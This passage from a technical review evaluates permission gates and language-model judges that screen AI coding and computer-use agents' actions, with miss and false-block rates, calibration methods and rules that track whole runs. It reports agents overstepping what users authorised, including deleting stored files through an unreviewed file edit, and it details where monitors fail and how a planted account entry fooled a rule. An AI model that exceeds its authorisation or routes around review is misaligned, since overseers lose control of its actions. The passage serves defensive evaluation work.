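| Route through the gate | Forbidden actions | Missed | Permitted actions | Wrongly blocked |
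|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project file edits, which skip the judge | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| Everything the judge reviewed | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The 51 misses in the top row are routing errors. File edits made up 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%), and auto mode allowed them all without consulting the judge. Most of these misses occurred in the storage chore. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it edited the project file that recorded them, which had the same effect. "Edits inside the project" was therefore a mixed category that auto mode always allowed. Even with a perfect judge, auto mode would have missed those 51 actions, which were 36% of the forbidden actions.

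Sending the edits to the existing judge would have helped only a little. If the judge had missed 70.3% of them too, about 36 of the 51 would still have gone through, and the overall miss rate would have fallen from 81% to about 70%. The problem may also be less common in practice than in the benchmark, because the benchmark simulates its services with files in the project folder. But Ji and colleagues point out that some real projects work similarly, such as those that define an organisation's servers in configuration files. As of November 2026, auto mode still allows edits in the working folder without review, except to a list of protected paths.

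The other 64 misses are errors of judgement. The judge blocked 27 of the 91 forbidden actions it reviewed (30%) and 22 of the 69 permitted ones (32%), so its verdicts gave almost no information about which actions were authorised.

The blocks depended more on how risky an action looked. When the request concerned production systems or branches on the server, the gate missed 75% of forbidden actions, compared with 88% for lower-risk requests, but wrongly blocked 35% of permitted ones, compared with 9%. This fits Anthropic's finding that the judge is better at recognising danger than consent. Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely only slightly, from 29.7% to 32.8%.

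### Why 17% and 81% don't contradict each other

A miss rate describes a judge on a particular set of actions. If a share wₖ of the forbidden actions is of kind k, and the judge misses a fraction mₖ of that kind, the overall rate is

m = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

Suppose a judge misses 10% of conspicuous forbidden actions and 75% of those that differ from a permitted action only in whose file they touch. It misses 16.5% of all forbidden actions if one in ten is of the second kind, but the same judge misses 68.5% if nine in ten are. The judge is invented, but the rates are close to the real ones.

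Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions, and somebody had noticed that each one went too far, so the set excludes oversteps that nobody noticed. AmPermBench is designed to put permitted and forbidden objects with similar names side by side. Its 81.0% also includes edits that no judge reviewed, so 70.3% is the better figure for the judge alone. The false-block rates differ for a similar reason, since most ordinary tool calls raise no question of authority. Ji and colleagues say that their result reflects a different workload and doesn't refute Anthropic's.

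Neither rate will carry over exactly to another organisation. A developer working alone in one repository is probably closer to Anthropic's conditions, and a team giving vague instructions about shared servers is closer to AmPermBench's. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that risky actions might pass if the user's intent was ambiguous. Agents often don't ask the user to clarify. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested three coding agents on requests that varied in how clearly they stated the user's intent and the target, and found that 56% to 68% of runs crossed at least one boundary.

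### Restrictions that nobody stated

AmPermBench's reference answers forbid touching a colleague's jobs even when the request mentions only "the stale jobs", so a judge may have had no way to know about the restriction. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in November with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and with Qwen Code, another coding agent. Claude Code's judge missed 54% of the forbidden actions it reviewed, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke only restrictions that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result.

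Most of these misses therefore came from an unstated rule. The researchers next added a sentence to each request that stated its scope, for example that the agent may delete only files from the development environment that belong to the user "alex" and to the login component. They then had each product judge the same recorded actions with and without this sentence:

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, scope stated |
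|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's rate on the original requests is higher here than the 54% it had during the tasks, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same action. When it judged the same 24 actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Auto mode's instructions treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised, so by that standard the judge should have blocked these actions. One could also argue that a careful employee wouldn't delete a colleague's files just because nobody had forbidden it. But the permitted actions followed equally vague requests, so a judge that applied the standard consistently would have blocked many of them too. Stating the scope reduced both kinds of error.

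Using a stronger model did not have this effect. Codex and Qwen Code missed at least as many actions when a stronger model from the same company judged them. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer every time it reached the reasoning stage, and auto mode treats a refusal as a block. On 224 permitted actions from other tasks, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

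Yang and colleagues also measured how much worse a judge performs when it can't read tool results. They gave nine models the same set of actions under a procedure based on Qwen Code's judge, which, like auto mode's, doesn't normally receive these results. With the original requests, adding tool results didn't help, and the judges missed 58% of forbidden actions without them and 62% with them. When the request stated its scope, adding tool results cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. The difference was greatest for cancelling jobs, where the command often contains only a job number. The judges missed 60% of these forbidden actions without tool results and 4% with them, because a judge needs to know both that the user may cancel only their own jobs and whose job this is.

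Stating the scope also changed what the agents did. When the three products repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentences, none proposed a forbidden action. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) found that, on harmless tasks, removing a statement of what the user had authorised raised Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour from 0% to 17.1%. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because Yang and colleagues wrote their sentences from the reference answers, so every sentence was complete and correct, whereas users may forget a restriction or get one wrong.

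### Codex and Cursor

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature in Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. The judge reviews an action only if the agent asks to go beyond those limits. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature changes who answers these requests but not the sandbox's restrictions.

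In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the judge, which approved 713. After four of the seven refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The 99% approval rate means the judge rarely interrupts the agent, but it doesn't measure how many approvals were right. The judge missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. As with auto mode, the company's own tests gave a much lower miss rate than AmPermBench did.

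Routing also limits what Codex's judge can catch. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may do harm inside the sandbox, where the judge never reviews its actions.

Some of the errors Codex's judge made on AmPermBench had a different cause from Claude Code's. It correctly found that the user had not authorised an action but approved it anyway. The judge rates separately how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 forbidden actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the action was reversible or small. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to change how the ratings determine the verdict. Whether it should depends on whether the operator wants to stop every unauthorised action or only the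 harmful ones.

The code editor Cursor also sends an action to a judge only if an allowlist doesn't cover it and it can't run in a sandbox. Cursor reports that the judge blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and interrupts about 7% of conversations at least once. These figures measure inconvenience and don't include a miss rate. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes the feature as a convenience that can err in both directions and advises users not to treat it as a security boundary.

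### Judging a click from the state of the screen

Some agents operate a computer through its screen, by clicking and typing. The text of such an action can be as short as "click at this position", so a judge has to know what is on the screen. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested judges that received the user's instruction, a screenshot, a structured description of the screen and the proposed action. The judges labelled each action as allowed, unrelated to the task but harmless, or unsafe. People had labelled the same 324 actions from the same information, so the correct labels didn't depend on facts hidden from the judges.

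The best of the four judges, which used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was right about 79.9% of the actions. It correctly labelled all 49 actions from ordinary tasks. The difficult cases were 58 actions from tasks in which the researchers kept the instruction but changed the computer's contents so that a natural shortcut would do damage. For example, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also holds history from other sites that the agent should keep. Clearing everything would complete the task but also delete the other records.

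The four judges were right on between 43% and 57% of these 58 actions, and the Gemini judge scored 50%. A judge that always answered "allowed" would have scored 53%, since 31 of the actions were permissible. All the models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also ran an agent on 45 complete tasks of this kind. Without a judge, it finished 28 safely and 17 unsafely. With the Gemini judge reviewing each action, it finished 28 safely and 15 unsafely. The judge turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another unsafe run, but also halted a run that had finished safely without it.

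## Measuring misses and false blocks

A judge that stops some harmful runs and also halts some harmless ones may or may not be worth having. That depends on how often it makes each mistake, which two rates measure:

miss rate = forbidden actions allowed ÷ all forbidden actions

false-block rate = permitted actions blocked ÷ all permitted actions

An operator needs to measure both the miss rate and the false-block rate, because a gate can eliminate misses by blocking everything or eliminate false blocks by allowing everything. These rates alone don't determine the gate's precision (the share of blocked actions that are actually forbidden), which also depends on how common forbidden actions are.

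### What to count

The evaluator first has to choose whether to measure errors per action, per task or per session. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Codex's judge missed 93% of forbidden actions, while 42% of the tasks ended with a forbidden change. For Claude Code the figures were 54% and 10%. The rate per action measures how well the judge catches forbidden actions. The rate per task is closer to what users experience, but it also depends on how often the agent proposes something forbidden. False blocks also add up over a session. If the judge blocks 0.4% of permitted actions and its errors are independent, about 11% of sessions with 30 permitted actions contain at least one false block.

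A label for one unit, such as a whole run, may not be correct for another, such as a single tool call. Ray logged every tool call an agent made on AgentDojo, but the benchmark records only whether the attack succeeded in the run as a whole. Labelling every call in a successful attack "forbidden" would have mislabelled the harmless lookups that came before the damage, so Ray didn't use the benchmark's labels to measure accuracy per call.

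An action's label should come from its effect and from what the user or the organisation has authorised, never from the gate's own verdict. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents in simulated companies, logs every call with its authorisation status and scores each run from the log and the final state of the system. The log catches violations that change nothing, such as an unauthorised look at a customer's file. Yang and colleagues labelled actions by their targets instead, so they counted as forbidden a trial run that changed nothing and two attempts to restart services that didn't exist. Leaving these out hardly affects their results, but it could matter in a smaller test.

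The count must also include actions that the gate never examined. A gate's log lists only what it reviewed, so the evaluator has to record actions where they take effect, for example in the tools or the operating system. Ji and colleagues found that including unexamined actions raised auto mode's miss rate on AmPermBench from 70% to 81%. The evaluator should count actions that the gate refers to a person separately, because they are neither misses nor blocks until the person answers.

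Finally, the evaluator should say where the cases came from. *DEPUTYBENCH* includes a set of tasks chosen partly by how models did on them, so a failure rate on that set isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary work.

### Intervals for small samples

Anthropic's test of auto mode on overeager actions found a miss rate of 17%, or about nine misses in 52 cases. Another 52 cases of the same kind would probably have given a different number. A 95% Wilson interval shows how uncertain the rate is. It contains every true rate p for which the observed rate p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors:

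|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval, with z = 1.96:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The judge missed 9 of 52 overeager actions, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. With ten times as many cases and the same observed rate, that range would narrow to 14% to 21%.

A test without any misses doesn't show that the miss rate is zero. With no misses in 52 cases, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 7%. The simpler textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), would have zero width here, which is one reason to avoid it for rare errors.

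Both formulas assume independent cases, but many tests reuse the same material. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests guardrails on 160 inputs, made from 40 scenarios with four authorisation contexts each, and notes that these are not 160 independent scenarios. If a judge got either all four versions of a scenario right or all four wrong, the test would contain only 40 independent results, and the correct interval would be about twice as wide. An evaluator can allow for this by resampling whole scenarios instead of single inputs.

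### When forbidden actions are rare

Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are forbidden. The gate has the rates that Anthropic reported for auto mode, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-block rate:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Permitted | 400 | 99,500 | 99,900 |

The gate stops most of the forbidden actions, but only 83 of its 483 blocks (17%) are correct. If 1,000 of the actions were forbidden, the same gate would make about 830 correct blocks and 396 false ones, so 68% of its blocks would be correct. A reviewer who reads only the blocked actions could therefore think the gate had improved when the agent had got worse.

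The uncertainty in the miss rate doesn't change this conclusion. Across the Wilson interval, the gate would make between 70 and 91 correct blocks, still far fewer than 400.

As with the git pushes, the total number of errors is a poor measure. The gate makes 417 errors in 100,000 decisions, while a gate that allowed everything would make only 100.

### Several forbidden attempts

An agent may propose more than one forbidden action. If the gate misses each with probability β, independently of the others, the probability of at least one miss in H attempts is

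1 − (1 − β)^H.

For five attempts at a 17% miss rate, this gives 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%.

The formula fails if the attempts resemble one another. If the agent proposes the same action five times and the judge always gives the same verdict, the probability of at least one miss is still 17%. If the judge never misses more than one of the five, it is 5 × 17% = 85%. Without an assumption about how the errors are related, the probability can be anywhere from 17% to 85%.

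Real judges' errors probably fall between identical and independent. Suppose the earlier invented judge, which misses 10% of conspicuous violations and 75% of subtle ones, faces five subtle attempts in a tenth of sessions and five conspicuous ones in the rest. Its average miss rate is 16.5%. If misses were independent, 59% of sessions would have at least one, but only 47% do, because the misses cluster in the subtle sessions. An agent that changes its next attempt after a block also breaks the independence assumption, and it may raise the risk.

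### The limit set by the gate's information

An operator can usually reduce misses by accepting more false blocks. Ray's Theorem 2 gives the best trade-off available. Let I be the information the gate uses, such as a command's category or a judge's score. Let roc_I(β) be the lowest false-block rate that any rule based on I can achieve while missing at most a share β of forbidden actions. The curve roc_I is called the Neyman–Pearson frontier. No rule, combination of rules or additional software that uses the same information can do better than this curve.

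The optimal rule depends on the likelihood ratio:

Λ(I) = P(I | forbidden) ÷ P(I | permitted)

A high ratio means that blocking actions with this information catches many violations for each false block. The gate should therefore block the actions with the highest ratio first and continue down the list until it meets its miss target. It may have to decide at random whether to block actions exactly at the cut-off.

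The invented gate for git pushes shows what this means for categories. Of 1,000 pushes, 30 leak private code. If the gate knows only that an action is a push, every action has the same likelihood ratio, 1, and blocking at random is the best it can do. Now suppose it also learns whether the destination is public:

| | Public destination | Other destination |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 27 | 3 |
| Permitted pushes | 97 | 873 |

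The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 for public destinations and 1/9 for the others. The gate should block public pushes first, which changes the frontier as follows:

| Highest acceptable miss rate | Lowest false-block rate, category only | Lowest false-block rate, destination known |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 5% | 95% | 55% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

Knowing the destination helps a great deal at a miss rate of 10%, but it doesn't help if the gate must catch every leak. This is because three leaks go to destinations that aren't public, perhaps another company's private repository, and the gate still can't distinguish them from ordinary work.

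The second part of the theorem explains why coarse categories can make the frontier worse. A category is computed from the action, so it can't contain more information than the action does, and it usually contains less. Statisticians call this reduced information a garbling of the original. A gate that has the full action can always compute the category and apply any rule based on it, so having more information never makes the frontier worse. The extra information improves the frontier only where it helps to separate forbidden actions from permitted ones.

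This applies to the best possible rule, but a real judge may use additional information badly. When Yang and colleagues added tool results and the targets' current details to the original requests, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%.

Ray found a similar difference between small models. Each of 123 pairs had the same proposed call and the same instruction behind it, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance. When judges also saw the source of the instruction, a model with 0.5 billion parameters still did no better than chance, one with 3 billion ranked the unauthorised version as riskier in 56% of pairs, counting ties as half, and one with 7 billion did so in 97%.

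The theorem also assumes that the gate's decisions don't affect what the agent proposes. If they do, a frontier measured on recorded actions may not apply to the running system.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

To find the frontier exactly, an operator would need to know the probabilities behind it. Conformal calibration is a method that needs only a sample of forbidden actions and works with any judge that gives scores. In Ray's version, the gate blocks every action that scores at or above a threshold, and the operator sets the threshold like this:

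1. Collect n forbidden actions and have the judge score them.
2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, τ.
3. Calculate (n + 1)τ and round down to a whole number k.
4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold. If k is 0, block everything.

For example, with 39 forbidden actions and a target of 10%, k is 4, so the threshold is the fourth-lowest score. If a new forbidden action of the same kind is ranked with those 39, it is equally likely to take any of the 40 places. The gate misses it only if it takes one of the lowest four, and the probability of that is at most 4/40, or 10%.

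The operator can set τ to δ/H to keep the probability of any miss in an episode of H actions below δ. This works even if errors aren't independent, because the probability of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the actions' individual miss probabilities. The operator can instead calibrate on whole episodes, which avoids dividing by H but requires enough representative episodes.

The resulting certificate holds only on average over possible calibration samples and future cases, so a particular threshold may not meet the target and the gate may miss a particular action. It also requires the forbidden actions in use to be exchangeable with those in the sample, meaning that their order carries no information. A new agent model or an attacker who has studied the judge can break this assumption. The certificate doesn't limit false blocks.

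A gate can therefore meet its target miss rate by blocking everything. It will do so if the sample is too small. A 5% target requires at least 19 forbidden examples, and the same target for an episode of 20 actions requires at least 399. Even with enough examples, the threshold will be very low if the judge gives some forbidden actions the same scores as harmless ones.

### Ray's test of 23 judges

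Ray calibrated 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo (97 users' tasks and 35 attackers' goals). The judges' AUC ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. AUC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen forbidden item above a randomly chosen permitted one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Larger models didn't consistently score higher, and no judge was significantly better than Gemma-2-9B, a small open model with an AUC of 0.813.

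With a target miss rate of 5%, all 23 calibrated gates blocked everything. Each calibration used half of the data, which included only 17 or 18 forbidden examples. That target requires at least 19, so even a perfect judge would have blocked everything.

The looser targets say more about the judges. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Target miss rate | Measured miss rate | Upper bound on miss rate | False-block rate |
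|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | – | 100% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 78% |
| 20% | 13.8% | 26.4% | – |

At the 10% target, the gate missed very little but blocked about four in five permitted items. At 20%, the measured rate met the target but its upper bound didn't, so Ray doesn't count this result as evidence that the gate met the target.

The judges read only instructions, without the tool calls or the preceding history. Some of the attackers' goals look harmless unless you know who asked for them, and the judges weren't given that information, so the test doesn't reliably show how a gate with full context would perform. On a separate set of 60 hand-written tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter judge calibrated to the 10% target missed 6.4% of the forbidden calls and blocked only 3% of the permitted ones.

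Ray recommends stating requirements as a pair of rates, for example at most 5% misses and at most 10% false blocks. Two judges with the same AUC can have very different false-block rates at the miss rate an operator can accept.

### Approval rules without recorded approvals

A rule written in formal logic has the same limit as a judge. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through a program that checks rules about sequences of events. They wrote five general rules, each requiring prior approval for one kind of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

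On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 runs without an attack (29.3%, Wilson interval 22.0% to 37.8%). On STAC, a collection of attacks that spread the harm over several steps, they flagged 347 of 483 (71.8%). The 29.3% is a share of whole runs, so it isn't comparable with auto mode's 0.4%, which is a share of actions. It measures how often a gate would have intervened, but nobody reran the agents to see whether they would still have finished their tasks.

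The rules fired so often because the recordings contained no approvals. An AgentDojo user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything later. "No payment without approval" therefore amounted to "no payment", and the rules flagged 79.2% of the harmless banking runs. By contrast, in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires confirmation, 52.5% of conversations contained an approval before the agent changed anything.

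Some AgentDojo recordings also showed whether a payment's recipient had appeared in earlier account data. Kekatos and colleagues used this to split the payments category and flag only payments to unknown recipients. The new rule flagged 6 of 25 harmless banking runs (24%), down from 11 (44%). Detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. Although 25 runs is a small sample, the new rule also removed 75 false alarms and added none on 700 harmless banking runs from many models.

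One version of this rule accepted any text that looked like account data, and another accepted only answers to lookups the agent had made. Both had the same error rates on the original recordings, but their results differed when the researchers planted a false account entry. The entry caused the first version to miss 94% of the banking runs it would otherwise have flagged, and the second to miss none.

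The code that sorts actions for a measurement can also be wrong. Kekatos and colleagues' program initially mistook some Slack tools for approvals because "Slack" contains "ack", one of the words it searched for. Correcting this and a related error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%. Under other reasonable ways of sorting the tools, the rate on harmless runs ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%. That range is wider than the Wilson interval, which covers only sampling error.

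### Blocking on any change

An agent's information can also go out of date between the moment it reads a record and the moment it acts. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared three guards that check for this just before a change reaches a database. Suppose an agent wants to publish a data snapshot that has passed validation:

| What changes in the meantime | Guard against any change | Guard against changes to the record | Guard that rechecks the conditions |
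|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | Block | Block | Block |
| Someone updates an audit field in its record | Block | Block | Allow |
| A monitoring note appears elsewhere | Block | Allow | Allow |

The researchers tested the three guards on 16 operations, including restarting jobs and granting access. All three blocked every dangerous change that the test's written conditions covered. Of 1,600 harmless changes, the guard triggered by any change blocked all of them, the guard triggered by changes to the record blocked 80%, and the guard that rechecked the conditions blocked none.

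The 80% follows from the test's design, because 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless changes altered the record. In another experiment, the same guard's false blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%. Operators can't use any of these rates without knowing how often records change harmlessly in their own systems.

Rechecking the conditions worked only for conditions that someone had written down. When the researchers tested five dangers that the conditions left out, such as an expired approval, this guard allowed the action in every trial. The two cruder guards stopped three of the five because they block on changes whether or not anyone has foreseen them, but they missed the two where the relevant change was in a different table. A record of no misses in thousands of trials therefore applies only to the kinds of danger that the testers included.

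### When people disagree about the label

Every rate so far depends on somebody deciding which actions were forbidden. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately difficult. The reviewers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One reviewer called 87 of the actions safe and another only 45, though some of this disagreement was built into the characters. The majority label matched Turan's own 74% of the time.

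People with written criteria agree more often:

- For *AURA-Eval* (2026), annotators agreed unanimously about the safety of 70 of 84 actions (83%).
- For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, two experts agreed on 34 of 40 borderline cases (85%).
- For *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators agreed on 210 of 216 runs (97%).
- For *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators gave the same score for the risk of an agent's tool calls 91.5% of the time, but the same score for its helpfulness only 49.6% of the time.

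Even a small share of wrong labels can badly distort a measured miss rate when forbidden actions are rare. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, 100 were forbidden and the gate missed 17 of them. If labellers mistakenly mark one in 1,000 permitted actions as forbidden, they add about 100 actions to the forbidden group, and the gate correctly allows nearly all of them. The evaluator then counts about 117 misses among 200 actions labelled forbidden, a miss rate of 58% instead of 17%. Rechecking every apparent miss would remove most of this error.

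Some disagreements come from a rule that doesn't settle the case, rather than from a mistake. Researchers often remove such cases. *LPS-Bench* excluded the six runs on which its annotators disagreed, and *AURA-Eval* dropped scenarios that had no clear user request. Removing unclear cases makes sense for checking an automatic grader against clear answers, but it overstates the accuracy of a gate, which has to decide on unclear actions too.

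A better method is to have people label the actions independently, keep the disputed ones as a separate group, and calculate the rates with that group counted first as permitted and then as forbidden. Suppose a gate allows 17 of 100 clearly forbidden actions and also allows 20 disputed ones. Its miss rate is 17% if the disputed actions count as permitted and 31% (37 of 120) if they count as forbidden. The rule's owner can narrow that range by deciding the disputed cases, but collecting more actions of the same kinds won't narrow it.

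## Handling sequences of actions and agents that retry after a block

Tests on single actions can miss two problems, however carefully people label the actions. An agent can break a rule through a series of steps that are each allowed. And when a gate blocks a step, the agent usually continues its task by proposing another, which may do the same harm.

### Steps that are each allowed

Suppose a purchasing agent may spend at most $500 a month on office supplies. In one month, three employees each ask it for a $200 chair. A gate that checks each order separately against the limit allows all three, so the agent spends $600. No single order breaks the limit, and nobody tried to get around it.

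As with a daily payment limit, the gate has to remember the total s that the agent has already spent this month. When the agent proposes an order for the amount v, the gate applies the test

allow the order ⇔ s + v ≤ 500

and adds v to s if the order goes through:

| Proposed order | Total so far | Total if allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0 | $200 | Allow |
| $200 | $200 | $400 | Allow |
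| $200 | $400 | $600 | Block |
| $90 | $400 | $490 | Allow |

The blocked order leaves the total at $400. If the gate had counted proposals instead of purchases, it would have recorded $600 and wrongly blocked the last order. Without the total, "an order for $200" is a mixed category, because it covers both the first chair, which is within the limit, and the third, which isn't.

### Rules about the whole run

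About one in six policies in coding agents' instruction files depends on several events. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a language for writing such rules and a gate that enforces them. The gate keeps a trace of the run. For each tool call, it records the tool, its arguments, relevant facts from the tool's database and the result. Rules use five predicates:

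| Predicate | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before | A matching call came earlier | Identify the customer before opening an order |
| After | A matching call comes later | Close every file that the agent opens |
| Seq | Two calls both happen, in this order | Use a resource, then dispose of it |
| Forall | Every call to a tool meets a condition | Never delete the root folder |
| Exists | At least one call meets a condition | Create a certain resource at some point |

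In one τ-bench case, a customer gave an order number and asked to return a digital camera. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language-model judge, opened the order and disclosed its details without first identifying the customer. Agent-C's rule requires that an earlier lookup found a customer and that this customer owns the order. If the rule required only that the agent had identified somebody, it would let customers read strangers' orders as well as their own.

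Agent-C adds each proposed call to the trace and checks whether any continuation could satisfy the rules. If none could, it rejects the call. The check uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. This method strictly enforces a Before rule but not an After rule, such as a requirement to close every opened file. Agent-C has to let an agent open a file because the agent may still close it later. If the agent tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C can only end the session with an error. A gate has the same problem with a payment that needs a later confirmation.

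After Agent-C rejects a call, the model generates a new one. If the model fails too many times, Agent-C puts an error message into its context. On τ-bench, Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance from 77.4% to 100% and its task completion from 71.8% to 75.2%. For GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also complied, so turning a violation into compliant work raises both figures.

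Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, subtitled "Policies on Paths", give a general form for such rules:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity, P is the path of steps it has taken, s\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a set of facts shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action proposed. It can forbid all external email, but not just the external email an agent tries to send after reading confidential data.

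The shared facts matter when no single agent's path shows the violation. For example, a bank may have to keep its advisers' knowledge of a pending deal away from its traders. If an adviser's agent reads about the deal and then delegates a task to a trader's agent, each may stay within its own permissions while together they break the rule. Shared facts also have to be up to date. If two purchasing agents share the $500 budget and both read a total of $400 at the same moment, each can place a $90 order that passes the test, bringing the total to $580. The gate therefore has to check the total and reserve the money in one step that no other agent can interrupt.

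A gate rarely has to store the agent's whole path. Kaptein and colleagues recommend storing a short summary, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a person has approved the action and how many steps the agent has taken. Such a summary can be too coarse, just as a category of actions can. For example, a gate that records only that the agent has read confidential data can block all later external email, but it can't block only the emails that contain the data.

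Their formula for combining several rules also needs care. It treats the probability of breaking at least one rule as

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

Ten rules that each give a probability of 10% produce a combined score of 65%. This is correct if the violations are independent, but if all ten rules respond to the same danger, the true probability may still be 10%. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments, and its example system uses the scores as severity ratings, not measured probabilities.

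### Predicting a violation

A gate can also estimate where a run is heading. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *PROBGUARD*, use the example of a household robot that must return to the kitchen within 10 minutes if it has left the stove on. ProbGuard works in four steps:

1. Experts choose predicates, here "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for at least 10 minutes". The answers at any moment form a symbolic state, so three predicates give at most eight states.
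2. The software records runs of the agent and counts how often each state follows each other state. In the example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, or 16.8%. The software normally adds one imaginary observation to every transition that is physically possible, so an event missing from the recordings doesn't get a probability of zero.
3. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which what happens next depends only on the current state. From it, the software calculates the probability that a run will stay safe from each state onward.
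4. While the agent works, ProbGuard intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold θ. It can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

On household tasks in a simulator, with an agent that used GPT-4o mini, the results were:

| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
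| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most of the harm, mainly because it stopped the agent from doing most of its work. Warning the agent at the same threshold let it do far more of the work but also allowed more unsafe behaviour.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. With θ at 0.3, it warned of the violation in advance in all seven scenarios and raised no false alarms on safe runs. However, three of the warnings came less than a second before the violation. Raising θ to 0.7 gave earlier warnings in four scenarios, but ProbGuard then flagged every safe run.

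### Two histories in one state

The three kitchen predicates have the same values whether the agent left one minute ago or nine minutes ago. The stove is on, the agent is out of the kitchen, and it has been away for less than 10 minutes. Suppose 95% of agents in the first situation return in time, but only 35% in the second. If the recordings contain both equally often, ProbGuard learns a single 65% probability of returning in time. It then intervenes in neither case with a threshold of 0.5 and in both with a threshold of 0.7, and no threshold makes it intervene only in the second.

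More recordings make the 65% estimate more precise but don't solve this problem. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantees cover errors from limited data but not errors from an abstraction that leaves out relevant history.

The remedy is to add the missing history to the state. One of their traffic rules requires a car to set off within 10 seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. They add a countdown of 100 steps, each a tenth of a second, so a car with nine seconds left is in a different state from one with half a second left. The countdown records the deadline correctly, but the chance that the car starts moving still comes from the original Markov chain. The prediction will therefore be wrong if a car that has waited a long time is less likely to move than one that has just stopped.

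### Why a blocked agent may try another way

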